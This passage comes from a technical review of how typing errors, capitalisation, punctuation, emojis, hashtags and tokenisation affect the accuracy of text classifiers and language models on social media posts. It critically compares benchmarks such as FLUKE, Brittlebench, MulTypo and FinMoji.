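Random noise may or may not alter the one important word in a post, so results vary slightly between runs with different random errors. Lee and Lee rebuilt their whole Korean benchmark with two more random seeds. The average moved by at most 0.07 points, and the largest spread in any single condition was 0.57 points. Their benchmark was very large, however. Zhu and colleagues used 1,000 examples per benchmark and three seeds, and found a standard deviation that was typically below one point.

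Repetition matters more for smaller tests, but researchers often skip it. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on 500 short user messages with one seed. Qwen2 7B, the most accurate model on clean text, lost almost nine times as much accuracy from typos as the newer Qwen2.5 7B. This is a reason not to choose a model by its accuracy on clean text alone. The factor of nine is unreliable, though, because a ratio changes a lot when the smaller loss is only a few messages. The study sensibly leaves models with very low clean accuracy out of its discussion, since a model that is mostly guessing has little accuracy to lose.

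Fine-tuning involves random choices, which can also make a classifier's results vary. Moradi and Samwald trained each model five times and found no significant difference between the runs.

### Tests based on linguistics

Random typos are only a small part of how people's writing varies. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) introduces 17 tests based on linguistic categories. Some change spelling, capital letters or punctuation. Others change the sentence structure, add a negation, or rewrite the text in casual English or Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole.

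GPT-4o made the changes, following instructions to alter as little as possible, and a program discarded versions that differed too much from the original. For the classification tasks, paid annotators first judged whether each text contained the intended change and was still fluent, then labelled it without seeing the original label. Otmakhova and colleagues updated the label if the correct one had changed and dropped the text if annotators could not decide. About 100 texts per test and task remained.

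Their score is the share of texts on which a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the example with 1,000 posts it would be 9%, because switching from one wrong label to another does not count. The score suits tests that change the correct label. When a negation turns a positive review negative, the model has to change its answer to remain correct.

The results for sentiment come from film-review sentences. Averaged over eight models, including fine-tuned BERT, GPT-4o and GPT-5, the scores were:

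| Change | Texts where correctness changed |
|---|---|
| Punctuation | 1.5% |
| Spelling | 2.1% |
| Capital letters | 2.5% |
| Casual style | 5.5% |
| Singlish | 6.5% |
| An added opinion word | 14.1% |
| Negation | 19.1% |

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that natural rewording generally does more harm than misspelling. The comparison is uneven, because a spelling test changes about one letter while the Singlish test rewrites the sentence. The study still helps balance those that use heavy noise, because a single error per sentence is closer to real posts, and such errors changed few results in this study.

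However, studies disagree about the effect of even one typing error. On sentences from the same collection of film reviews, Moradi and Samwald found that one character-level edit lowered BERT's accuracy by 17 points on average. In FLUKE, a spelling change affected whether BERT was correct on only 4 of 100 sentences. Moradi and Samwald describe five sentiment labels where FLUKE has two, and finer distinctions are easier to disrupt, but that may not explain the whole gap. FLUKE's small samples also make its results for individual models uncertain. The confidence interval around BERT's 4% runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, so the difference between BERT and GPT-5, which had no changes in 100 sentences, could be partly due to chance.

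### Brittlebench

Brittlebench is the broadest of these tests. Romanou and colleagues applied 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover school and university subjects, logic, mathematics and common misconceptions. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models of different sizes. They also tested some of these models on code writing and school maths. None of the texts are social media posts.

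Their main idea is to split the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let $p_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that the model answers correctly, and $\bar p$ the average of these shares over all $N$ questions. Then

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

The left side is the total variance. The first term on the right is item difficulty, which is large when a model gets some questions right in every version and others wrong in every version. The second is prompt sensitivity, which is large when the model gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. The brittleness score is prompt sensitivity divided by total variance.

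Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, always misses 20, and gets each of the other 20 right in half of its versions. Its average accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each of those last 20 questions has a variance of 0.25 and the rest have none, so prompt sensitivity, the average across all 100 questions, is 0.05. The brittleness score is 0.05 / 0.21, or 24%.

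The score was about 50% for most of the open models and above 25% for the two commercial models. Because the score is a share, it can be high even for a model that rarely fails. A model that always gets 98 of 100 questions right, and the other two right half the time, has a score of about 50%. Romanou and colleagues similarly argue that wording matters more on benchmarks once models have mastered the content. The accuracy drop is more useful for estimating how many posts will be mislabelled.

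The next table gives that drop in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples. Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
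| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces, split or merged words and missing small words such as "the". They hurt every model by a similar amount, and larger models did only slightly better. Typos were the most harmful of these changes for GPT-5 and most of the open models. Extra spaces hurt Claude Opus 4.5 more than typos, which lowered its score by 4.3 points. The differences between models are uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues recalculated the averages with different mixes of the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the average was 4 to 10 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4 to 17 for GPT-5.

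Padding adds five identical characters at each end of the question. Quotation marks lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 points and Qwen3 8B by 16.5, but GPT-5 by only 0.8. Spaces raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.5 points. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks left Llama 3.1 8B at 10.7% accuracy, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model probably often failed to answer in the required form, a familiar problem with prompted classifiers whose answers must match a list of labels. Many prompts put quotation marks around a post, but usually only one at each end, which is a much milder change than five.

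A single kind of change also altered how the six open models ranked in 63% of cases. Two changes together, tested on Qwen3 8B, usually did more harm than one, and some pairs lowered its accuracy by up to about 45%. This matters because social media posts often combine a typo with odd spacing and stray punctuation.

A drop in score needs interpreting because its cause may not apply to other tasks. On the code-writing benchmark, Qwen3 32B solved 0.9% of the tasks after word-level changes, down from 37.2%. The model had copied split words from the question into its programs, which then could not run. A classifier that returns only a label can't fail in this way.

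Brittlebench runs each model only once on each version of a question, so its estimate of prompt sensitivity includes any random variation in the model's answers. Romanou and colleagues therefore call the estimate an upper bound.

Zhu and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on four reasoning benchmarks. With one letter wrong in a tenth of the words, its average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% for keyboard slips and to 85.8% for swapped letters. In its reasoning mode, keyboard slips lowered its accuracy by 14.7 points, compared with 8.0 for the much older GPT-4o. Newer models and longer reasoning do not seem to remove the problem on such tasks. The paper reports conflicting results for Llama, so the exact sizes of these drops may be unreliable. The results may also not carry over to classification, because picking a label for a post takes fewer steps than solving a maths problem.

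### A similarity score is not a decision

Some studies do not look at labels at all and measure how far noise moves a text's vector. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024), in *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, compared clean and damaged texts with it and concluded that large language models are quite robust to common errors. These are their average similarities, multiplied by 100, after one kind of damage:

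| Text | GPT | BERT | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners and students (BEA-19) | 98 | 98 | 50 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 98 | 99 | 83 |
| Sentences by English learners (JFLEG) | 92 | 93 | 11 |

The table does not support the conclusion. BERT looks as robust as GPT in it, although keyboard errors sharply lowered BERT's F1 on IMDB reviews in Kumar and colleagues' test. LLaMA scored far lower than either. Singh and colleagues suspected that LLaMA handles short texts badly, and its similarity rose by 54% when they joined up to ten sentences together. The GPT results come from an OpenAI model that only turns text into vectors, so they are weak evidence of which labels a prompted GPT model would choose.

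A cosine similarity of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, and whether a change of that size affects the classification depends on its direction. A fine-tuned classifier prefers label 1 to label 2 when $(w_1-w_2)\cdot h + b_1 - b_2$ is positive. A small shift in the vector $h$ along $w_1-w_2$ can reverse the decision for a post near the boundary, but a shift of any size at right angles to $w_1-w_2$ doesn't change the choice between those two labels.

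Some of Singh and colleagues' changes deleted words or replaced them with their opposites, which can reverse the meaning of a review. If the similarity stays near 98 when such changes are included, it is probably a poor guide to meaning. Singh and colleagues also discarded texts that shared too few words with the original, which removed the most heavily damaged cases.

Brittlebench directly compares the two kinds of measure. The altered questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.962 to the originals, but typos still lowered the eight models' accuracy by between 4 and 9 points.

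## Typing errors: how much accuracy they cost

Published estimates of how much accuracy language models lose to typing errors range from none to more than 35 percentage points. In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) put typos into exam questions and concluded that they severely harmed the performance of GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. At the heaviest setting, they altered 30 to 40% of the words, with up to three wrong letters in a word. Brittlebench's typos are even heavier, but newer models lost 4 to 9 points on its exam questions. Losses are mostly smaller when models choose a label for a short text, with some striking exceptions.

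### How MulTypo makes a typing error

Most test programs change letters at random, which can turn "water" into "wakter", an error that hardly anyone would type. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built MulTypo, a program that imitates slips on a physical keyboard in twelve languages. The user sets the noise rate as a share of words. At 10%, a post of ten words gets one error and a post of four words gets none, because the program rounds to the nearest whole number. For each error it makes three random choices:

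1. **The word.** A word's chance is proportional to the square root of its length, so "drinking" is twice as likely to get an error as "no". After each error, that word's chance of another one halves. The program never touches numbers, whether in digits or in words.
2. **The letter.** The first letter always stays as it is. From the second letter to the last, the chance rises steadily until it has doubled. In "water", the "a" has a one in six chance and the "r" a one in three chance.
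3. **The kind of error.** Replaced, missing and swapped letters each make up about 28% of errors, and extra letters make up 15%. A replacement comes from the key directly to the left or right, so "e" can become "w" or "r". Two letters can swap only if different hands type them, which rules out any swap inside "water", since the left hand types all five.

Zhao and colleagues then asked at least 15 people per language to judge whether the typos looked natural. Each person saw 30 sentences, half with MulTypo errors and half with the same four kinds of error placed without keyboard rules. On average, English readers found the typos natural in 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences and 4.8 of the 15 others. MulTypo did significantly better in every one of the twelve languages except Arabic, where readers found six or seven sentences of each kind natural. Heavier noise looked less natural in every language,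 which is a reason to be wary of tests that damage 40 or 70% of the words.

MulTypo imitates only the typing errors people make on physical keyboards. Many people write posts on phones, where they make different errors and autocorrect can change a mistyped word into another correctly spelled word.

### Sentence pairs and sums

Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo to test 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They added typos to the test texts and the worked examples but not to the instructions. One task was language inference, a form of classification with three labels, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Another task was solving school maths problems.

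With typos in 10% of words, the Qwen models' accuracy on language inference hardly changed. Even at 70%, the OLMo models lost less than ten points. Arithmetic accuracy fell much more, from about 48% to 33% for the instruction-tuned Gemma models when 40% of words had typos. A model can choose a label from part of the text, but a maths problem takes several steps, and misreading a word at the start makes them all wrong.

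Zhao and colleagues also compared three sources of errors on Gemma 3 4B in English, German, French and Hindi. The Wikipedia errors are real mistakes that other researchers collected from its edit history. The table gives accuracy in percent at three noise rates, measured as a share of words.

| Source of errors | Inference, 10% | 40% | 70% | Arithmetic, 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
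| Random letters | 56.3 | 48.8 | 40.7 | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| Wikipedia edits | 57.7 | 50.2 | 38.8 | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
| MulTypo | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |

Realistic typos did much less harm than random ones on arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training text already contained similar errors. MulTypo's rule about numbers may also have contributed to the gap, if the random generator lacked one.

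On language inference, however, the source of the errors made almost no difference. Similarly, in a separate test on Qwen3 4B, the gap between MulTypo and random errors was far from statistically significant at every noise rate. This result suggests that the random errors used in many classifier studies do not by themselves greatly exaggerate the accuracy loss, but the noise rates in those studies are a bigger problem.

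The table also weakens the claim that language inference is robust to typing errors. As MulTypo noise rose from 10% to 70%, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 56% to 43%. Guessing among three labels is right 33% of the time, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

Adding worked examples to the prompt did not make models more robust to typos. Zhao and colleagues tested prompts with zero, one, three and five examples. The examples had correct answers but contained typos at the same rate as the test text. Up to three examples made the Gemma and Qwen models more accurate, but the gap between their accuracy on clean and noisy text stayed nearly the same. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, also raised accuracy without narrowing the gap.

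### Short messages with sixty possible labels

Typos reduced some models' accuracy far more in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, the study of 41 models. Its 500 messages were requests to a voice assistant, and each model had to choose one of 60 labels, such as "alarm query", for each request. A program added typos by inserting, deleting and replacing random letters. The requests averaged about seven words, so one typo in a request of average length damaged about a seventh of the words.

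The results cover the 28 models that got more than 30% right on clean text. Typos cost them between 1.3 and 25.9 points. Swapping neighbouring words cost 2.2 points on average, and removing capitals or punctuation cost almost nothing. These four models show the spread:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss from typos | Accuracy with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.4% | 1.3 | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 6.9 | 57.3% |
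| Qwen2 7B | 71.8% | 11.7 | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 25.9% |

The study concludes that accuracy on clean text does not predict robustness. The examples fit that conclusion, but the study does not report how strongly the two are correlated across the 28 models.

The last column is more useful for choosing a model than the number of points lost. Qwen2 7B lost far more points than Qwen2.5 7B, but the two were about equally accurate on messages with errors. Because Qwen2 7B is much more accurate on clean messages, it would label more messages correctly overall unless at least about nine in ten contained errors like those in the test.

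Two of these figures need particular caution. Qwen2.5 7B had the smallest loss of 28 models, but this was in a single run with one random seed, so the result is probably partly luck. DeepSeek's loss may come partly from the test's limit of 20 output tokens. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they answer, and a smaller DeepSeek model scored zero because its reasoning used up the whole limit. If garbled requests led to longer reasoning, the larger model would also have reached the limit more often. The study also gives no typo rate, so its noise can't be compared with that in real messages.

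### Missing letters and missing words in tweets

Abusaqer and Saquer (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, tested a fine-tuned classifier on actual tweets. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to sort hateful tweets by target: age, ethnicity, gender, religion or something else. They then damaged 3,000 tweets in six ways. On the undamaged tweets the classifier had an F1 of 97.5, here an average weighted by class size, on a scale of 0 to 100. Its F1 after each change was:

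| Change | Mild | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters deleted (5, 10, 15%) | 92.6 | 85.5 | 76.2 |
| Characters replaced (5, 10, 15%) | 92.3 | 86.3 | 79.0 |
| Characters inserted (5, 10, 15%) | 93.4 | 87.9 | 81.2 |
| Words deleted (10, 20, 30%) | 94.2 | 91.3 | 87.1 |
| Abbreviations (10, 20, 30%) | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Slang (10, 20, 30%) | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

Deleting 15% of characters lowered accuracy by 21 points. If each character had a 15% chance of being deleted, about 56% of five-letter words lost at least one letter, so the tweets were barely legible. At the mild setting, about 23% of such words lost at least one letter, and accuracy fell by 4.9 points. Removing 20% of the words lowered accuracy slightly more than the mild setting did, by 6.2 points.

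Abusaqer and Saquer's experiment shows only that a handful of slang and abbreviation substitutions are harmless, although they conclude that both of their models are remarkably stable under such changes. The slang scores are the same at every level, and accuracy differs from the score on undamaged text by one tweet in 3,000, most likely because their program found very few words to replace. The scores for abbreviations also stop changing after 20%.

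Every tweet in the test was also hateful, so the classifier never had to tell hate speech from ordinary posts, which is the decision most platforms care about. RoBERTa scored 97.5 on these tweets but 95.0 in the main experiment, which used tweets held back from training. Some of the 3,000 tweets had therefore probably been in the training data, which would inflate the starting score and exaggerate the drop.

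Abusaqer and Saquer's own model adds a small graph of facts about the five categories to RoBERTa. It did not do much better, losing 18.9 points at 15% deletion.

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) also compares typos with missing words, using prompted models. A GPT model, Llama and BlueBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, classified damaged tweets by sentiment and damaged medical abstracts by disease. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about medical notes. The study applied each kind of damage at three strengths, giving 24 combinations of model, task and strength for each kind.

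With typos, performance improved or fell by less than 5% of the original score in 15 of the 24 combinations. With deleted words, this was true in only 8, and performance fell by more than half in 4 others. Typos never caused a fall that large.

It is unclear how heavy the typos were, because Joshi and colleagues describe the rate once as 10 to 50% of all characters and once as a share of words, with 20 to 50% of the letters in each chosen word altered. Either way, the noise was far heavier than ordinary typing errors, so the finding that missing words do more harm than typos is fairly safe.

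Some of the damaged texts scored better than the originals. One abstract about gallbladder cancer was labelled "digestive system disease" in the dataset, but the model classified it as a tumour. When noise corrupted the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the dataset's label. The abstract fits both labels, so an improvement like this reflects the choice of label more than the model's ability.

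### Model size

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, measured flip rates on decision models of different sizes. A decision model takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in one step, without generating text. It behaves like a fine-tuned classifier, except that its labels can change with every request.

The 450 test texts were ordinary sentence pairs for language inference, sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, and invented notes about emergency patients. Delaunay put a typo in 20% of the content words with three or more letters but did not change negations such as "not". The last two rows of the table give results for a general model, Qwen3.5 4B, prompted in two ways.

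| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy drop | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.42B | 77.6% | 4.9 | 7.8% |
| Tev1 | 0.8B | 73.6% | 9.8 | 16.0% |
| d1 | 3B | 92.4% | 11.3 | 13.6% |
| Tev1 | 4B | 94.7% | 3.3 | 8.0% |
| Nimble | 9B | 95.6% | 3.8 | 6.0% |
| Clef-Flash | 9B | 91.3% | 7.8 | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5, one-token answer | 4B | 90.9% | 7.6 | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5, structured answer with reasons | 4B | 91.8% | 10.4 | 14.9% |

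Delaunay concludes that robustness improves steadily with size, but the table only partly supports this. Tev1's flip rate halves between 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. However, the smallest model in the table has the second-lowest flip rate, and the flip rates of the two models with 9 billion parameters differ by more than four points.

Laya's stability overstates how well it handles typing errors, because a model that gives most texts the same answer will seldom change it when a letter is wrong. Laya answered "implies" for 76% of the misleading sentence pairs, and it labelled only 49% of the clean patient notes correctly.

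Other evidence on model size is also mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that, averaged over all their tasks, typos in 10% of words lowered the smallest Gemma model's score by 9.9%, the middle one's by 5.7% and the largest one's by 3.7%. For the Qwen models, again from smallest to largest, the drops were 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%. Larger models are usually somewhat more robust, but a model's size doesn't reliably predict how robust it will be.

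The form of the answer may also matter. The same Qwen3.5 model changed 14.9% of its labels when it had to give a structured answer with reasons, and 10.7% when it answered with a single token. Tev1 4B, the same model with added training for decisions, changed 8.0%. These differences are 12 to 31 texts out of 450, so they are suggestive at best.

### Repeated clues, labels and tokenisers

The task often matters more than the model. Delaunay's figures for the 0.8-billion-parameter Tev1 model show how much flip rates can vary by type of text:

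| Text | Typos in 5% of words | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence pairs | 2% | 9% | 17% |
| Misleading sentence pairs | 0% | 13% | 28% |
| Patient notes | 1% | 4% | 3% |

Accuracy on the patient notes was stable because the notes repeat the evidence. A note about a stroke may mention both a sudden facial droop and slurred speech, so a typo in one leaves the other intact. In a short sentence pair, one word can decide the answer. The zero in the second row is probably there because 5% of the words in such short texts rounded down to no typos.

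A social media post can resemble either kind of text. In the invented flood post about Mill Road, the hashtag also mentions the flood, so a typo would not hide the topic. But the family's need appears only in "no drinking watr", and the label "requests or urgent needs" depends on that phrase.

Typos plausibly do more harm when a model has many labels to choose from, because more of the labels are similar. On the voice-assistant requests, the most common mistake for 21 of the 41 models was to confuse "play music" with "music query", even on clean text. A small change in how a model interprets a request is enough to move it from one label to the other.

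The number of labels does not explain everything. In the health study, the tweets had two sentiment labels and the medical abstracts had three, but the tweets suffered more. Across all kinds of damage and measures of performance, scores fell by at least 5% in 65 of 108 cases for the tweets and 37 of 108 for the abstracts. Redundancy again seems to explain the difference, since abstracts are longer and repeat their subject. Settling the question would require varying the number of labels while keeping the texts the same, which none of these studies did.

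Tokenisers also account for part of the spread, since a wrong letter makes the tokeniser split the word differently. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, found that those that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those that use smaller pieces. A word split into several pieces may keep most of them after a typo.

Models with the same tokeniser can still have quite different flip rates. Tev1, Nimble and Clef-Flash all derive from Qwen3.5 and share its vocabulary, yet their flip rates in Delaunay's test range from 6.0 to 16.0%. Training and size must explain most of that difference.

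The loss also depends on the language. With typos in 10% of words, Zhao and colleagues' Qwen models scored 5.6% lower in English and 17.5% lower in Bengali, averaged over tasks. The Gemma models scored slightly higher in English with typos than without, but 11.9% lower in Russian. Losses measured on English posts are probably smaller than those in languages with other scripts.

### From test rates to real posts

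Dawkins and colleagues seem to have found a misspelling rate of 1.7% on X. The lowest rate in any of these tests, Delaunay's 5% of longer words, is about three times that. MulTypo's lowest rate is six times the rate on X, and the mildest character noise in the hate speech experiment damages about thirteen times as many words.

The loss on real posts can be roughly estimated by assuming that it grows in proportion to the number of damaged words. The eight set-ups in Delaunay's main comparison lost 3.3 to 11.3 points at 20%, which scales down to between 0.3 and 1 point at 1.7%. The hate speech classifier's loss of 4.9 points scales down to about 0.4. These estimates are probably a little high, because that classifier's loss grew faster than the noise did, so the first few typos did the least damage. As a partial check, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that one decision model lost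 0.7 to 2.2 points on average when tested with typos in 10% of words and with a mixture of typos and other noise.

The average accuracy loss is less than a point, but it falls entirely on posts that contain misspellings. If misspellings occur independently, a 26-word post has a 36% chance of containing at least one, so accuracy on the affected posts drops by roughly 0.8 to 2.7 points.

Other counts of noisy texts are of the same order of magnitude, though they measure different things. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to check 500 real chatbot inputs and found that more than 40% contained a typo, a grammatical mistake or irrelevant content. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 14% of health search queries contained typos.

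Misspellings are not really independent, because some people make many more than others. Someone typing in a hurry during a flood might misspell one word in five. For that person's posts, the losses of 3 to 11 points at Delaunay's 20% misspelling rate are a better guide than the average.

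## Emojis, hashtags, punctuation and unusual characters

Typing errors nearly always make a post harder to classify. The effect of special characters is less predictable because it depends on the tokens they produce and how much they reveal about the right label. A comma rarely affects the label, an emoji may be the only clue to the writer's mood, and a word in unusual letters may be unrecognizable to the model.

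### How a tokeniser reads each kind

Punctuation causes the least trouble. BERT's tokeniser splits every punctuation mark from the neighbouring word, so "flood!" becomes the normal token for "flood" followed by a token for "!", and removing the mark leaves the word intact. Removing marks inside a number matters more, because the blood pressure reading "68/40" becomes "6840" without its slash.

The effect of capital letters depends on the tokeniser. The most common English version of BERT converts text to lower case first, so capitals can't affect it, but most general language models keep them. A byte-pair tokeniser treats "water" and "WATER" as having no letters in common, and is more likely to split the rarer capitalised form into several pieces.

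Computers usually store text in the UTF-8 format, in which an English letter takes one byte and most emojis take four. The folded hands in the invented flood post are the bytes F0 9F 99 8F, and a rocket is F0 9F 9A 80. A byte-pair tokeniser merges these bytes only if they appeared together often enough in its training text. A popular emoji therefore becomes one token, while a rare one may remain as many as four, and most other emojis share the first two. Combined emojis are longer. The emoji of a family of four takes 25 bytes because it consists of four separate emojis linked by three invisible joiners.

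WordPiece, the method BERT uses, replaces anything it can't match with an "unknown" marker instead of falling back on bytes. *FinMoji* converted a sentence with emojis into tokens and back for six models. Only Twitter-RoBERTa, which had trained on about 124 million tweets, returned the emojis. The other five returned the unknown marker, so a rocket emoji and a bear emoji would have come out the same. WordPiece also replaces a whole word with the marker if any part of it has no match, so an emoji typed after a word without a space can erase the word too.

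Hashtags join several words without spaces. BERT's tokeniser splits the "#" from "#millroadflood" and searches the rest from the left, which may not produce "mill", "road" and "flood". In lower case, nothing marks where one word ends, so "#nowhere" could mean "nowhere" or "now here". Tokenisers that keep capitals are more likely to split "#MillRoadFlood" correctly, because a small letter followed directly by a capital is rare in ordinary text and seldom leads to a merge.

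Stretched words and lookalike letters behave more like typing errors. "So" is one token, but "sooo" and "soooooo" may split into different pieces, and the model has probably learned only the common lengths. A Cyrillic "а" has different bytes from the Latin "a" it resembles, so a single one can break up a word as a wrong letter would. Bold letters meant for mathematics take four bytes each, so "Help" grows from four bytes to sixteen, none of which match the ordinary word. Some tokenisers convert these bold letters to plain ones first, while others split the word into fragments.

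### Capital letters and punctuation

Tests of capitals and punctuation have found small effects. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* reports results for 28 reasonably accurate open models on 500 requests to a voice assistant. Converting the requests to lower case changed accuracy by exactly 0.0 points for every model, though this result may mean very little. Removing punctuation raised accuracy by 0.24 points on average, or about one request in 500, and no model lost more than 0.8 points or gained more than 1.9.

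A change of exactly zero in all 28 models is suspicious, because altering even a few dozen requests would very likely have changed at least one model's answer. The requests were probably in lower case already, so lowercasing them changed nothing, and few may have contained punctuation. The study may still be right that capital letters and punctuation don't matter for such requests, but this experiment is weak evidence for social media posts, which have plenty of both.

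Delaunay ran a more informative test by lower-casing 450 sentence pairs and patient notes and removing their punctuation. Across eight set-ups, between 0.9% and 6.0% of the labels changed, with an average of 4.3%. Accuracy fell in seven of the eight set-ups. The effect ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 0.4, with an average loss of 2.2 points. The same set-ups lost more accuracy when a fifth of the longer words had typos, even though lower-casing and removing punctuation altered nearly every text. Because Delaunay made both changes together, the results don't show which one reduced accuracy.

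The smallest Tev1 model changed only 2 to 3% of its labels on sentence pairs but 11% on patient notes, whose labels had changed least with typos. A plausible reason is that the notes contain readings such as "68/40", which lose their meaning without punctuation. Accuracy on the notes still rose by 3.3 points, or five notes out of 150. The model had labelled only 62% of the clean notes correctly, so many of the labels that changed were already wrong.

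In film reviews, Otmakhova and colleagues likewise found that small changes to punctuation or capitals seldom mattered. Punctuation can still help a classifier trained to use it. *FinMoji* describes an earlier study of a million posts on StockTwits, a social network for investors, in which using emojis, punctuation and word pairs together improved sentiment classification. Repeated exclamation marks, like stretched vowels, are evidence of feeling.

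### What emojis add

*FinMoji* measured how much information emojis carry by training the same classifiers on three versions of the same posts: the text without emojis, the emojis alone, and both. The dataset contained 528,000 StockTwits posts, half marked by their writers as bullish (expecting a price to rise) and half as bearish (expecting a fall).

The simplest classifier was logistic regression, which gives every token a weight and adds the weights up. Each word, emoji or punctuation mark $t$ in a post first gets a value that is high if it makes up much of the post and few other posts contain it:

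$$x_t=\frac{n_t}{n}\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{N}{N_t}\right),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_t w_t x_t)}}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of times the token appears in the post, $n$ is the post's length in tokens, $N$ is the number of posts and $N_t$ is the number that contain the token. Training sets $b$ and the weights $w_t$, and $p$ is the probability that the post is bullish. The researchers also fine-tuned six neural models. For the five whose tokenisers lose emojis, they replaced each emoji with its name. The F1 scores were:

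| Classifier | Text only | Emojis only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Twitter-RoBERTa | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Five other BERT models | 0.80–0.82 | 0.69 | 0.86–0.87 |

Adding emojis improved every classifier by four to six points. Logistic regression did almost as well with emojis alone as with text alone, and it beat five much larger neural models when the input was only emojis. Twitter-RoBERTa scored about the same whether it received the emojis or their names, so its advantage probably comes from its earlier training on tweets.

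Models also need fewer training examples to learn from emojis than from text. With 1,000 training posts, logistic regression reached about 72% accuracy on emojis alone, but it needed more than 10,000 posts to pass 70% on text alone. One reason is that some emojis almost always appear with the same label. Of the posts containing one common emoji, 96% were bullish, and 97% of those containing another were bearish.

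The six-point gain applies only to posts that contain emojis, because the researchers left out all others. About 14% of the 18.5 million posts they collected had emojis, so the gain across all posts would be less than one point. Without their emojis, a quarter of the posts in the sample have at most 20 characters, so the text-only classifiers often had very little text to classify.

Each version of the text had its own classifier, so the comparison shows how much information emojis contain. It does not show how a classifier trained with emojis would react if a cleaning program later deleted them, and the loss might be more than six points.

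An emoji's meaning also varies between platforms and posts. The most common emoji on StockTwits ranked only 97th on Twitter. Posts with two to five different emojis were more often bullish, while those with ten or more were the most bearish. A classifier trained on investors' emojis would therefore probably misread many of the same emojis in posts about a flood.

### Emojis among a classifier's errors

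Belisario, Hale and Rocher (2025), in *Into the crossfire*, fine-tuned a Portuguese version of BERT to find tweets that report shootings in Rio de Janeiro, for a Brazilian organisation that records them. On 1,211 posts that one of the researchers had checked by hand, the classifier made 89 mistakes, 61 of which were missed reports. Emojis appeared in 23% of the misclassified posts and 13% of the training messages. Belisario and colleagues conclude that the model struggles with emojis and long texts, though the difference in emoji frequency may not mean that emojis caused the errors.

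The comparison can't show that emojis caused the mistakes, because the 23% describes misclassified test posts and the 13% describes training messages. If 13% of the test posts also contained emojis, the classifier was wrong on about 13% of the posts with emojis and 6.5% of the rest. If 23% of the test posts contained them, the two error rates were the same. The share may well have changed, because the test posts came from April 2023 and the training messages from earlier years. The 23% is also based on only about 20 posts with emojis, so chance alone could put the true share anywhere from about 15% to 33%.

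The misclassified posts were also longer, averaging 104 characters compared with 80 in the training data, which left more room for emojis. Some may have been song lyrics. Belisario and colleagues mention that music-note emojis can mark a quoted song, and people who used the system said that it sometimes misclassified lyrics. A lyric about gunfire is hard to tell from a report of gunfire even without emojis, and a music-note emoji might make it easier.

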